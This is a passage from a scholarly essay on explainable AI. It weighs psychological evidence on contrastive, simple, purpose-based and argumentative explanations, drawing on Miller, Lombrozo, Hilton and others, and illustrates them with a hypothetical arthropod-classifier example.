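Hesslow's first test would have shown that eight legs alone do not explain the label "spider", because a beetle with eight legs would not get that label. Only the four differences together pass the test. Miller's theorem that contrastive causes satisfy Hesslow's conditions also starts from the full set of differences.

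Miller complains that most AI methods for answering "why not?" questions are counterfactual rather than contrastive, because they make no explicit use of the difference between the fact and the foil. He concedes that the gap may be trivial for the algorithm but calls closing it "a crucial step" in helping people understand. This is a prediction about people, which Miller says needs further research.

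### Does every why-question have a foil?

Many why-questions clearly have a foil. In the survey, Miller goes further and writes that research indicates "people request only contrastive explanations". But he also reports that Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber reject this. They distinguish four types of question, shown here with arthropod examples:

| Type | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why does *a* have property P? | Why did the system label image J a spider? |
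| P-contrast | Why does *a* have P rather than Q? | Why a spider rather than a beetle? |
| O-contrast | Why does *a* have P, while *b* has Q? | Why is J a spider, while K is a beetle? |
| T-contrast | Why does *a* have P now, but Q at another time? | Why is J a spider today, when it was a beetle before the last update? |

According to Van Bouwel and Weber, people typically ask plain-fact questions because they are curious about how something fits into the world, and the answer should trace an unbroken causal chain. They ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. Weber and Van Bouwel (2009) later add, in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, that people also ask contrastive questions when they want to put something right. They imagine two neighbouring cities that always suffer cholera together after heavy rain, until one year only one of them does.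 The healthy city has built a sewage system since the last outbreak, so the other city can learn from the contrast what to do.

They also describe comparative questions, which are about what two cases have in common, such as why both John and Peter stole something. "Why did the system get both of these images wrong?" is a similar question. It is important for anyone checking a classifier, but it appears to have no foil.

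Petri Ylikoski separates the P-contrast from the O-contrast and T-contrast. In the latter two, the second event really happened, so Ylikoski calls it a surrogate instead of a foil. It stands in for a claim about how the first case could have turned out. Miller calls questions that compare two actual events "bi-factual", and in 2021 knew of no AI research that addressed them. There is some demand for such comparisons, since some intensive-care clinicians using an AI diagnosis tool in a study by Wang and colleagues wanted to see past patients who had looked similar but hadn't necessarily received the same diagnosis.

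Ylikoski is nevertheless what Gijsbers calls a contrastivist, someone who holds that all explanation is contrastive. So is Khalifa, a self-described "card-carrying explanatory contrastivist", who points out that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is very different from explaining why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology. Examples like this show that the foil can change the answer, but not that every question has a foil.

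Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about two facts. David-Hillel Ruben added that P must have prevented Q. Lipton replied that a preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. If answering the contrastive question required first explaining why he saw *Jumpers*, the preference couldn't answer it. Gijsbers gives the example of someone who keeps sticking a knife in his own hand and explains that putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. That explains why he chose the knife over the fire, but not why he is hurting himself.

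The opponents have a reply, which Gijsbers finds in the work of Christopher Hitchcock. They can read the contrastive question as "why *Jumpers*, given that it was one or the other?", which makes it a plain question with part of the answer already assumed.

Contrastivists can supply a foil for any plain question by reading "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?" Ruben called the longer form "a tedious pleonasm". According to Miller, Lipton objects that an answer would have to include all the causes of P. In the arthropod system, for example, explaining why image J is a spider rather than not a spider requires all five features, including the missing stinger, because changing any of them would give "unknown". Lipton also argues that not-P is too vague, since there are so many ways for something not to happen. A specific foil narrows them down and holds fixed whatever it shares with the fact.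 The claim that every why-question has a foil therefore holds only if not-P counts as one, although it provides neither of these benefits.

Gijsbers thinks the remaining dispute is merely verbal. On this view, a full answer to a plain question would include everything that made a difference to the event, and contrastive answers are parts of it. Nobody can give a full answer for a real event, and contrastive questions have no complete answers either. For example, if a colleague falls past the office window, one can explain why he isn't safely inside by saying that he jumped, that he was suicidal, that he had seen no psychiatrist, that he distrusted doctors after they amputated the wrong leg, and so on.

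This is persuasive for events in the world, but a small program is different. The arthropod system has five inputs and one table, so an explainer can answer "why is it a spider?" completely in one sentence, as long as the question isn't about where the table came from. An input-output explanation, which covers every feature, is therefore a reasonable answer to a plain question asked out of curiosity.

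The support for "only" is also weaker than Miller's survey suggests. Miller cites Lipton among those who think all why-questions are contrastive, but in *Making a Difference* Lipton writes only that many of them are, and Gijsbers describes him as agnostic about the rest. Lewis treated plain and contrastive questions as separate kinds. The evidence from users that Miller cites includes studies by Lim and Dey, who found that people often asked "why not?" about systems that respond to their surroundings. That is good evidence that contrastive questions are common, which is enough reason for designers to take them seriously.

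### When nobody states the foil

Even when a question has a foil, people often leave it out. Miller's example is "why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the alternative was to leave the door closed. It fails if the person asking wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is also a reason to do that. Hilton (1991) gives the question of why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan, where the answer depends on the implied contrast. If the contrast is with North Korea in 1951, the answer might be that in 1945 the Americans had no fear of nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) also holds that the relevant alternatives often depend on context, including the interests of the person who asks.

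Miller says people are good at inferring the foil from wording and tone, but he expects that getting it from the user may be difficult or even impossible for machines. A system could ask, or it could guess from what would normally have happened. Miller also suggests tracking the user's gaze or gestures. A loan system that only approves or refuses, for example, doesn't need to guess because each decision has one possible foil, although a rejected applicant might still want to know why the bank approved her neighbour.

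An explanation that addresses the wrong contrast can be worse than a vague one. Suppose the arthropod system labels an image as a fly and the entomologist, who expected a bee, asks why. The system wrongly infers that she expected a beetle and replies that the animal has five eyes, whereas beetles have two. The reply is true and meets the Difference Condition for a beetle, but bees have five eyes too. She needed to hear that the animal has two wings and no stinger. If she doesn't realise that the system answered a different question, she may conclude that it distinguishes flies from bees by counting eyes.

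A full list of the features would have taken longer to read, but it would have included the wings and the stinger. An entomologist could have found the relevant difference in it herself, though someone who doesn't know what a bee looks like could not. The system could instead show every contrast, which is manageable when four labels give three possible foils, but not when a thousand give 999.

Sometimes the person asking has in mind a foil that the system could never have produced. Miller's third condition then fails because no situation in the model leads to that outcome, so there is no contrastive cause to cite. Miller concludes that the explainer should say the foil is impossible, as the system in the survey does when the user asks why image J isn't an octopus.

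## Which causes people pick and rate as good explanations

A contrast often leaves several causes, as with the four differences between a spider and a beetle. Miller's second finding, that explanations are selected, is about how people choose among them. Psychologists ran most of the experiments behind this finding to learn how people explain everyday events to each other. The experiments didn't compare contrastive explanations with feature scores, so they support the headline claim only indirectly. Some recorded the explanations people gave, others which explanations people chose or rated highly, and a few tested what people learned or predicted.

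### Unusual causes

The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded in 1986 without oxygen in the atmosphere, but people blame its faulty seals. Miller uses this example to illustrate the abnormal conditions model, which Hilton and Slugoski (1986) proposed and tested in two experiments in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*. According to the model, which resembles Hesslow's account of the burning barn, people explain an event by citing a condition that was necessary for it and is absent from the normal cases they have in mind. People don't cite oxygen because it is present at every shuttle launch.

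Hilton and Slugoski were arguing against theories based on covariation, meaning how far an effect comes and goes with a possible cause. The best known was Harold Kelley's, which described people as "intuitive scientists" who infer causes much as a statistician does in an analysis of variance. Cheng and Novick (1992) defended covariation, but argued that people compute it only over a limited set of events that the context suggests. For a possible cause $i$ and an effect $e$, people estimate

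$$\Delta P = P(e \mid i) - P(e \mid \text{not } i)$$

If the set contains only shuttle launches, oxygen doesn't count as the cause because every launch has it, so there are no launches without it to compare. Faulty seals do vary between launches and make an explosion more likely. The two theories therefore give the same explanation for the Challenger explosion, and choosing the set of events has much the same effect as choosing a foil. By 1991 Hilton was trying to fit the rival models into one framework based on counterfactual reasoning.

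Causes can also stand out for reasons other than being unusual. In one experiment described in Miller's survey, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine being a relative of Mr Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car, and to complete a sentence beginning "if only". People tended to change Mr Jones's route home if the story made it unusual, or the time he left work if he had left early. But people who imagined being the teenager's relatives more often changed what the teenager did. Miller also describes a similar experiment by Girotto and colleagues, in which four things made a man late home to his dying wife. People overwhelmingly chose to undo his decision to stop at a bar, wherever it came in the sequence.

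These two experiments recorded which events people imagined happening differently, which is not quite the same as how they would explain the accident. Hilton and colleagues asked people to rate explanations directly. In one story, ice on a road caused an accident. The water had come from a storm, from someone who put it there by mistake, or from someone who sprayed the road on purpose. People rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst.

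People seem to look partly for someone to blame in these stories. This part of the evidence applies poorly to an image classifier, where none of the five features is a person's decision. It may apply better to a loan refusal, where the applicant chose the loan amount, though not their age.

### What the listener already knows

An explainer might also leave out the oxygen because everyone knows about it. Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993), in *Attribution in conversational context*, tested whether speakers consider what their listener already knows. As Miller describes the task, participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a fight at school. The report covered both George and the circumstances of the fight. Participants then explained the assault to someone they were told already knew about George, the circumstances or neither. They tended to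 cite whatever the listener didn't know.

In a second experiment, participants explained the same event differently to people with different knowledge. Slugoski and colleagues also looked at self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to suit the people present. Some earlier work had predicted that high self-monitors would tailor their explanations more than others, but they did so no more, and possibly less.

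The experiments are good evidence of which explanations speakers give, but they didn't measure whether listeners preferred the tailored explanations or learned more from them. The researchers also told participants what the listener knew, an advantage most AI systems lack. If the arthropod system wrongly assumes that the entomologist has noticed the missing wings, it may leave out the one feature she needed to hear about.

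### Features that set a category apart

Miller also describes the experiment closest to the arthropod example, by Chin-Parker and Cantelon. They showed people robots from different categories. One group described particular robots, and the other explained why a robot belonged to its category. The people who described robots mentioned more features overall, while those who explained concentrated on the features that distinguished the categories. Similarly, someone describing a beetle might mention its six legs, but someone explaining why it is a beetle and not a fly would have no reason to, because flies also have six legs.

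This supports the idea that people produce contrastive explanations without being told to, but it doesn't show that they would rather receive the short list than the long one. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo propose a rival account, in which explaining leads learners to look for unifying patterns. A feature shared by every robot in a category, and by no others, is both a contrast and a unifying pattern, so people could pick it out for either reason.

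Looking for patterns can make people worse at handling exceptions. In a study by Williams and colleagues that Miller reports, people learned to sort items into categories from examples. Some explained the categories to themselves, while others only thought aloud. Those who explained did better on items that fitted the general pattern but worse on exceptions. The same could happen to an entomologist checking the system for its ten wrong labels, since those are exceptions. But the learners in the study made up their own explanations, and reading one that a machine provides may have a different effect.

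People's choice of features also depends on what comes to mind. Cimpian and Salomon argue that people tend to explain things by their built-in features and neglect outside factors such as history. When people are asked why they find spiders scary, they are more likely to mention the legs than a parent's fear of spiders, even though people with a phobia of spiders are more likely to have relatives who share it. If people judge AI systems the same way, they may accept "it has eight legs" as an explanation for a label when it matters more that the training data contained hardly any beetles.

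Which features seem distinctive may also vary from person to person. Altenhof and Lupyan (2025) point out in *The role of contrast in category learning* that people may learn the same word through different contrasts. An entomologist who learned what a spider is by comparing it with mites, which also have eight legs, might find "eight legs" a poor answer.

### Simple explanations and likely ones

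Read and Marcus-Newhall ran an experiment with the story behind Miller's pregnancy example, but without the probabilities. People rated pregnancy higher than the combination of three separate causes, whether they were judging how good the explanations were or how likely. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, pointed out that people might have preferred pregnancy because it was more probable, not because it was simpler. If each cause is about equally likely, three are less likely to be true together than one is alone.

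To separate the two, Lombrozo invented diseases on an alien planet, so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about real ones. An alien called Treda has two symptoms. One disease causes both, and two others cause one each. Participants chose the explanation they found most satisfying. When they weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

In the next experiment, 144 students also read how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50 aliens, but the other two ranged from rare to very common. In the most extreme case, 610 aliens had one and 620 had the other. If the two are independent, about 610 × 620 / 750, or 504, aliens should have both, which makes that explanation ten times as likely as the single disease. Yet 39% of students still chose the single disease. In a third experiment, 108 people didn't read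 the numbers but saw pictures of aliens testing positive or negative for each disease, and the results were mostly similar:

| Odds of one disease against two | Aliens expected to have both, out of 750 | Chose one disease after reading numbers | Chose one disease after seeing aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 3 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 56 | 89% | 59% |
| 2 to 3 | 73 | 61% | – |
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 67% | 56% |
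| 1 to 10 | 504 | 39% | 41% |

So base rates changed people's choices but didn't remove the preference. Lombrozo measured what was left by fitting

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = a + b \ln r$$

where $p$ is the share of people who chose the single disease and $r$ is the odds in its favour. If the share matched the true probability, $a$ would be 0 and $b$ would be 1. For the students who read numbers, $b$ was 0.8, not clearly different from 1, while $a$ was about 1.3. Since $e^{1.3}$ is nearly 4, the group behaved as if the simpler explanation started out four times as likely as the other. This describes the group and not necessarily anyone in it. The same figures could come from some people who always chose the simpler explanation and others who did the sum.

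Most of the students could have done the calculation, since 69% correctly solved a separate problem that required the same kind. In the last experiment, Lombrozo told some participants that about 73 aliens had both diseases. Of these, 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of those who had to work out the number themselves. When people were asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, 46% chose the single disease, which was not clearly different from 61%.

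The preference for simple explanations also seemed to distort what people remembered. After seeing the aliens, people estimated how common each disease was. When the simple explanation, a single disease, was the less likely one by two to one, those who chose it guessed that 19% of aliens had the disease, while those who chose the other explanation guessed 8%. The true figure was about 7%. Lombrozo thinks the choice distorted the estimate, rather than the reverse, because the gap appeared only when the simple explanation was improbable.

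Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, tested one reason for the preference, in three studies with 982 people in the United States. They suspected that people ignore the causes an explanation says are absent. Suppose that causes A, B and C are independent and each is present 80% of the time. A produces both effects, while B and C produce one each. If people compare "A" with "B and C", the simple explanation wins by 80% to 64%. But the full explanations are "A, but not B or C" and "B and C, but not A":

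$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 3.2\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 12.8\%$$

The complex one is now four times as likely. People tended to ignore the absences even when the explanations stated them, but less so when the researchers gave the absences a role in producing the effects.

### When people prefer more causes

Other researchers have found that people prefer complex explanations to simple ones. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes work by Zemla and colleagues that found this preference for explanations from Reddit. In a controlled follow-up, people preferred explanations with two causal mechanisms to explanations with one. Explanations with more causes can include more about how those causes work, and Zemla (2023) later found, across five experiments, that including mechanisms was one of the things that weakened the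 preference for simplicity.

The preference for simple explanations also depends on the task. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* found, in a study of 544 adults, that the preference was strong when either one cause or two could explain two separate effects, as with Treda. It was modest when one cause competed with two that jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement. *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* found a stronger preference for simplicity in physical systems than in social ones, and in systems where causes always produce their effects than in those governed partly by chance. In experiments with 2,820 people that Neuroscience News covered in *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, the preference often shrank or reversed once people had statistics about how common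 or reliable the causes were.

Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as simple. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes the total number of causes in an explanation from the number left unexplained, and finds that people care about the second. By that measure, a long chain that starts from one cause is still simple. An explanation can therefore show the steps between input and output, as Albini and colleagues ask, and still be simple if those steps lead back to only a few starting points. Their tree of 73 arguments had many more starting points than that.

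A bigger obstacle to applying any of this to feature scores is that Lombrozo's participants didn't know which diseases Treda had and were choosing between rival guesses. With the arthropod system, the features used are already known, and the question is how many of them to mention. Someone who finds one disease more believable than two might still want to see all five features that led to a label. The song recommendation experiment by Kulesza and colleagues is closer to that situation, and its participants liked accurate but incomplete explanations least.

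### Irrelevant information

The best argument in this literature against listing everything is the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken the influence of relevant ones. Nisbett and colleagues had demonstrated it before Tetlock and Boettger (1989) ran the grade-prediction study that Miller cites, reported in *Accountability*. The study had 160 participants, and the average grade was 3.0. The irrelevant facts included that the student, Robert, was cheerful and that he played tennis a few times a month. In earlier tests, at least 80% of people had rated each irrelevant fact as useless for predicting grades.

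When people knew only how many hours Robert studied, their predictions were 0.58 away from the average. Adding the irrelevant facts cut this to 0.32. The effect was much stronger among people who expected to justify their predictions in an interview, whose distance from the average fell from 0.62 to 0.11. Evidence that did point the other way, such as a hard-working student finding his courses boring, brought theirs only slightly lower, to 0.08. These people seemed to be trying too hard to find meaning in everything. One decided that Robert's cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality, and so of poor grades.

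The basic dilution effect has held up well. *The Moral Dilution Effect* found it in judgements of good and bad people across four studies with 2,535 participants. The role of accountability is less certain. Auditors also show the effect, but *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) reports that earlier studies had found that making auditors accountable didn't change its size.

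Researchers also disagree about what causes dilution. Tetlock's follow-up with randomly selected facts suggested that it depends on people assuming that a speaker is being relevant. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (Igou and Bless, 2005) likewise found no dilution when people had reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied. But *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (Kemmelmeier, 2007) reanalysed Igou and Bless's data and found at most weak support for that account. If Kemmelmeier is right, telling users that a program prints every feature automatically may not prevent dilution.

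These experiments all measured predictions or judgements about people, not what people thought of explanations. In the table of scores for image J, the missing stinger contributes only 0.02 out of 0.65, so it is the obvious candidate for diluting the other evidence. If it did, the entomologist would be less confident that the animal is a spider. Lower confidence would be unhelpful on the 90 images the system labels correctly, but it might help her catch some of the ten it gets wrong.

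## Explanations by purpose, the other meaning of functional

Most of the causes in those experiments came before their effects, as a disease comes before its symptoms. People also explain things by what they are for, which is the psychologists' sense of "functional". Aristotle counted purpose as one of four kinds of cause. Miller illustrates them with the question "why does this pen contain ink?", which has an answer of each kind:

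| Kind of cause | What it cites | Why the pen contains ink |
|---|---|---|
| Material | what the thing is made of | The pen's material stops the ink leaking out |
| Formal | what kind of thing it is | It is a pen, and pens contain ink |
| Efficient | what brought it about | Somebody filled it |
| Final | what it is for | Pens are for writing, which takes ink |

All four answers can be true of the same pen. Psychologists usually compare the last two, which they call mechanistic and teleological explanations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly distinguishes two senses of "why", which are "how come?" and "what for?" Gravity explains how planets came to be round, but they aren't round for any purpose. Ball bearings are round because manufacturers make them that way so that they will roll.

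A table of feature scores and the statement "it has eight legs and beetles have six" both answer the question "how come?", so the main claim compares different answers to the same question. If "functional" instead means "by purpose", the claim becomes that people prefer contrastive and argumentative explanations to explanations by purpose, and there is evidence against that.

### Do people prefer purposes to mechanisms?

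Some of the contrary evidence comes from Miller's own survey, which reports that people prefer an explanation of what an object is for to one that cites a mechanism. Miller cites *Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo, 2010), but its experiments mainly tested which events people count as causes. When people thought about an event in terms of purpose, they cared whether the effect depended on the cause, but much less whether a physical process connected the two. When they thought about mechanisms, both mattered. These results show that thinking about purpose changes how people think about causes, but they don't show that people prefer explanations by purpose.

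Lombrozo also made the claim directly in an interview with Steve Ayan, *Why We Wonder Why*, where she said that people are often more attracted to purposes than to mechanisms. She said, for example, that people would rather explain a cup's handle by the need to lift the cup without burning their fingers than by how the factory shaped it.

Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, describe an experiment by Deborah Kelemen that made people choose between a physical cause and a purpose. For example, participants had to say whether a rock was pointy because bits of stuff had piled up on it or because being pointy kept animals from sitting on it. Children preferred the purpose for every kind of thing, including rocks, while adults preferred it only for artefacts and parts of living things.

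### When adults accept a purpose

Purpose explanations seem to get time backwards, because they explain filling a pen by the writing that happens afterwards. In 1976 the philosopher Larry Wright avoided this problem by proposing that a function explains a feature exactly when the feature exists because it serves that function. Animals have eyes, for example, because eyes let them see. Natural selection can make this true without anyone intending it.

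Lombrozo and Carey tested whether people follow Wright's rule. In their first experiment, 36 Harvard undergraduates read short stories, including one about Sally, who owns a park where tourists picnic in caves. There were three versions:

- Sally enlarges the caves so that they will echo more loudly.
- Tourists prefer large caves for their echoes. Sally doesn't know the reason, but she notices that large caves are popular and enlarges the rest.
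- Sally enlarges the caves by accident while reinforcing them, and the tourists happen to love the echoes.

The students then judged several answers to the question "why are Sally's caves large?" For the caves, the purpose explanation was that larger ones produce audible echoes. When the maker had the function in mind, 86% accepted the purpose explanation. Acceptance fell to 50% when the function had an effect that the maker didn't know about, and to 17% when the change was an accident. The results didn't clearly differ between stories about caves, artefacts and parts of animals.

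At least 92% of participants accepted the mechanistic answer, "because Sally enlarged them" or its equivalent, in every version. Those who accepted an answer also rated how satisfying it was, from 1 to 7. The mechanistic answer averaged 5.3 both when the maker intended the function and when the maker didn't know about it. The purpose answer averaged 5.8 in the first case and 4.2 in the second. Lombrozo and Carey don't report whether either difference was statistically significant. At most, people found the purpose answer slightly more satisfying when the maker intended the function.

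Wright's rule would also allow the purpose explanation in the second version, because Sally would not have enlarged the caves without the echoes. A second experiment, with 32 students, checked whether people had missed this counterfactual. In one story, a genetic engineer gives all his gophers pointy claws because customers like them, without knowing that the claws help to destroy weeds. For stories like this, students agreed in 81% of answers that the maker would probably not have made the change if it had lacked the function, but they accepted the function as an explanation in only 53%. People can therefore know that a counterfactual is true without accepting the matching explanation.

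When a story explained that lemurs had evolved large eyes through natural selection, 94% of participants accepted that lemurs have large eyes because large eyes are better for catching bugs. When the story said that anthropologists had bred the lemurs for their eyes, 78% accepted this explanation, and the difference was not statistically significant. Lombrozo and Carey concluded that people accept a purpose as an explanation if it helped to bring the thing about through a process that follows a general pattern. They suggest that explanations serve to pick out information useful for predicting and changing things later.

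### Purposes that are popular but wrong

People also accept purposes that played no such role. In 2009 Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset asked undergraduates to judge whether statements were good explanations of why things happen. Some had to answer fast, some had moderate time pressure and some had no limit. Those under time pressure accepted more purpose explanations that science doesn't support, similar to "rain exists so that plants can grow". They judged the control statements no worse, so they weren't just making more mistakes of every kind.

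*Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (Kelemen, Rottman and Seston, 2013) reports the same test on physical scientists from leading American universities. The scientists accepted fewer unsupported purposes overall than undergraduates or other adults of their own age, but they too accepted more when they had to answer quickly. In a second study, they did no better than humanities scholars. The researchers concluded that long education reduces the tendency to accept such purposes, but that training in science doesn't reduce it further.

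This is evidence of what people will endorse, not of what they prefer. The participants judged each statement by itself and never had to choose between a purpose and a mechanism. Someone who agrees in a hurry that rain exists for plants might still choose an explanation based on evaporation if offered one. The students in Lombrozo and Carey's experiments were also free to accept several answers, and many accepted both a purpose and a mechanism.

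The results are a warning for designers who want to copy whatever explanations people find natural. If a program gave a false purpose for its output, users in a hurry might be especially likely to accept it.

### What people think "why" is asking

In *Understanding “Why”* (2022), Joo, Yousif and Keil argue that people can endorse purpose explanations without reasoning unscientifically, because "why" can ask for two different kinds of information. In *Implicit questions shape information preferences* (2020), the same researchers found that people usually take "why" to ask about purpose when the subject is an animal or an artefact. When the subject is a non-living natural thing, such as a rock, they take "why" to ask how it came about.

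This is close to the pattern in Kelemen's forced choices, where adults chose purposes for artefacts and parts of living things but not for rocks. They may have chosen the answer that fit the question as they understood it. If Joo and colleagues are right, an experiment with an ambiguous "why" question and one answer of each kind partly measures how people interpret the question.

What people plan to do with an explanation also affects how they rate it. Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, showed 412 people descriptions of invented organisms and artefacts. One was of glentas, ocean microorganisms whose light-seeking receptors make them rise to the surface by day, where they replenish their oxygen. Participants rated explanations of why a glenta rises, on a scale from 1 to 9. A mechanistic explanation cited the receptors,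 a purpose explanation cited the oxygen, and a category explanation was only that it is a glenta and glentas rise.

Most participants knew that after each rating they would have to predict whether a new item had the same property. Some would learn the new item's category, some whether it had the same internal cause, and some whether it had the same need or purpose. A fourth group only rated explanations. The average ratings were:

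| What participants would use for their predictions | Mechanism | Purpose | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 7.46 | 7.27 | 4.03 |
| Cause | 7.44 | 6.57 | 3.64 |
| Purpose | 6.64 | 7.49 | 3.52 |
| No prediction | 6.76 | 7.22 | 3.04 |

People whose prediction task called for one kind of explanation rated that kind higher than people with the other two tasks did. Those who expected to reason from causes rated mechanism explanations above purpose explanations, and those who expected to reason from purposes did the reverse. Across all groups, purpose explanations averaged 7.15 and mechanism explanations 7.07, not a significant difference. The effects of the task were small, as Vasilyeva and colleagues had expected. But everyone had already read all the facts, so the ratings could not have shifted because one explanation gave more new information than another.

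The same could apply to the arthropod system. An entomologist who wants to predict its next label needs to know which features affect the label, while one deciding whether to use it on pictures of octopuses needs to know what the system is for.

### Purposes can answer contrastive questions

Vasilyeva and colleagues draw on van Fraassen's distinction between the alternatives in a question and the kind of answer that counts as relevant. Asking why kangaroos have long tails rather than short ones involves a different foil from asking why they have long tails rather than long front paws. A biologist could answer the first question with a mechanism, by describing how the tail develops, or with a purpose, by saying that a long tail helps with balance. Both answers address the same contrast.

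Willie Sutton's reply to the priest also gave a purpose that explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. But a purpose doesn't always explain why one thing was done rather than another. If a car overtakes a slow vehicle, reaching its destination may not explain why it overtook rather than waited, since it would have got there either way. Saving time would explain the choice.

*People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* reports a driving experiment in which people rated purpose explanations above counterfactual ones. To get purpose explanations, the researchers asked the people writing them why the car "took these actions over different actions to reach its goal". To get counterfactual explanations, they asked for changes to the scenario that would make the car act differently. Because the purpose explanations answered a contrastive question,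 the result doesn't show that people prefer purpose explanations to contrastive ones.

It also doesn't show that people prefer purposes to mechanisms. The third set of explanations described what had influenced the car, such as pedestrians waiting to cross. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated these an estimated 0.10 points higher than the counterfactual explanations, and rated the purpose explanations 0.09 points higher than the counterfactual ones. Both leads are small, and 73% of the explanations mixed at least two types. But in all three sets, people gave higher ratings to explanations in which they saw more about the car's goals or intentions. This was the best single predictor of both quality and trust, although it is only a correlation, and people may have seen more purpose in explanations they already liked.

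A counterfactual can also convey a purpose. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" gives only the trigger, while "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" gives the purpose of stopping. In an argument about whether the car should have stopped, the same fact could be a reason for stopping, and the risk of a collision from behind could be a reason against it.

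Ranking purposes, contrasts and arguments from best to worst therefore makes little sense. People ask for a purpose when they want to know what something is for, and for a contrast when they expected something else. They need reasons for and against when they have to decide whether to accept a conclusion. A single explanation can give all three, but a good explanation of one kind may not help someone who wants another.

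### Whose purpose does a program have?

Programs have purposes in at least the sense that pens do, because somebody designed them for a use. The arthropod system's message that its function is only to classify arthropods describes its designers' purpose. This is a good answer to a question about octopuses but a poor one to "why did you label image J a spider?", because the designers' purpose is the same for all 100 images, including the ten that the system gets wrong.

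A self-driving car is a more promising case, because it has a destination and chooses between routes and manoeuvres. People readily explain its actions by purpose. Even when the researchers in the driving experiment asked only for a description of the car's actions, 38% of the answers contained purpose phrases such as "to let" or "in order to". Half of the writers explained a "self-driving car" and half a "car", and purpose appeared about as often in both groups' explanations. This comparison covers only the writers, because the raters were all asked about a self-driving car.

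The researchers suggest that it is convenient to reason as if machines had beliefs and desires, as when people say a laptop "won't talk to the printer". They don't conclude that people think cars have minds. They see the results as support for building systems that plan explicitly towards goals, since these would be easier to explain by purpose. SHAP offers no straightforward way to generate a purpose explanation.

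## Explaining as a form of arguing

The best answer may be a purpose, a mechanism or a contrast, depending on what the listener wants to know. The psychologist Denis Hilton based a theory of explanation on this idea. Like Miller, Hilton separates finding a cause from explaining it. An engineer can work out alone why a rocket exploded, for example, but explaining it requires a listener. Miller quotes Hilton's view that the explainer must "resolve a puzzle in the explainee's mind" by closing a gap in the explainee's knowledge.

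Hilton argued that explainers follow the same rules as people in any other cooperative conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice had set these out as four maxims:

- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the listener needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, applied the maxims to newspaper reports on the Challenger disaster. Someone who knows nothing about rockets can't see how cold weather at the launch is relevant to the explosion until she learns that the boosters had rubber seals, which stiffen in the cold. Someone who already knows about the weather would learn more from hearing about the seals. The explanation "something about the booster rocket" is very likely to be true but too vague to help anyone. The *New York Times* kept making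 its explanation more precise, even though each new version was more likely to be wrong. Hilton concluded that a good explanation needs more than a high chance of being true.

Hilton also tested whether people distinguish an explanation's truth from its relevance, using two examples from Einhorn and Hogarth. In one, a man with lung cancer sues the factory where he works, which has nine times the cancer rate of comparable industries. When people learned that he smoked heavily and that lung cancer ran in his family, they became less convinced that the factory had caused his cancer. In the other, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. When people learned that this was a routine factory test, they still believed that the watch broke because the hammer hit it, but rated this a less informative, less relevant and worse explanation. The hammer hits every watch in the test, so a fault in the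 glass better explains why this one broke.

People can therefore give an explanation a low rating without doubting it. If users rated a table of feature scores poorly as an explanation, the rating wouldn't show whether they disbelieved the scores or found most of them irrelevant.

Hilton's model is less useful when the listener doesn't believe the answer. Miller draws on Antaki and Leudar to consider what a system should do in that case.

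### Speakers who back up their claims

Antaki and Leudar started from the idea that people in ordinary conversation are concerned with arguing, that is, with justifying what they say and answering actual or possible objections. They analysed one conversation, looking at what the speakers claimed to be valid and the authority with which they spoke. On this analysis, most of the apparent statements of cause backed up a claim, and Antaki and Leudar concluded that ordinary explanation needs an argumentative model. Their conclusion broke with attribution theory, the tradition in social psychology that treats explaining as reporting a cause.

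Their example, which Miller repeats, is "the water is hot because the central heating is on". If the listener already knows that the water is hot, the speaker is explaining why. If the listener doubts that it is hot but knows that the heating is on, the speaker is giving her a reason to believe it.

Speakers can also justify the act of saying something. In *Claim-back and other explanatory genres in talk*, Antaki and Leudar (1990) distinguished claims about content from claims about a conversational move. Someone who says "Are you busy? Because I need help with this table" is presumably making the second kind of claim, since needing help justifies the question but doesn't cause anyone to be busy.

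Miller's summary makes the 1992 finding sound broader than it was. Miller writes that "a majority of statements made in explanations" are claim-backings, but Antaki and Leudar counted only remarks that looked like causal attributions, and only in one conversation. Miller also describes claim-backing as justifying that a particular cause was the real one. That would make arguing an addition to a causal explanation, needed only if someone disputes the cause. But in the hot water example, the argument replaces the causal explanation, because the speaker is defending the claim that the water is hot.

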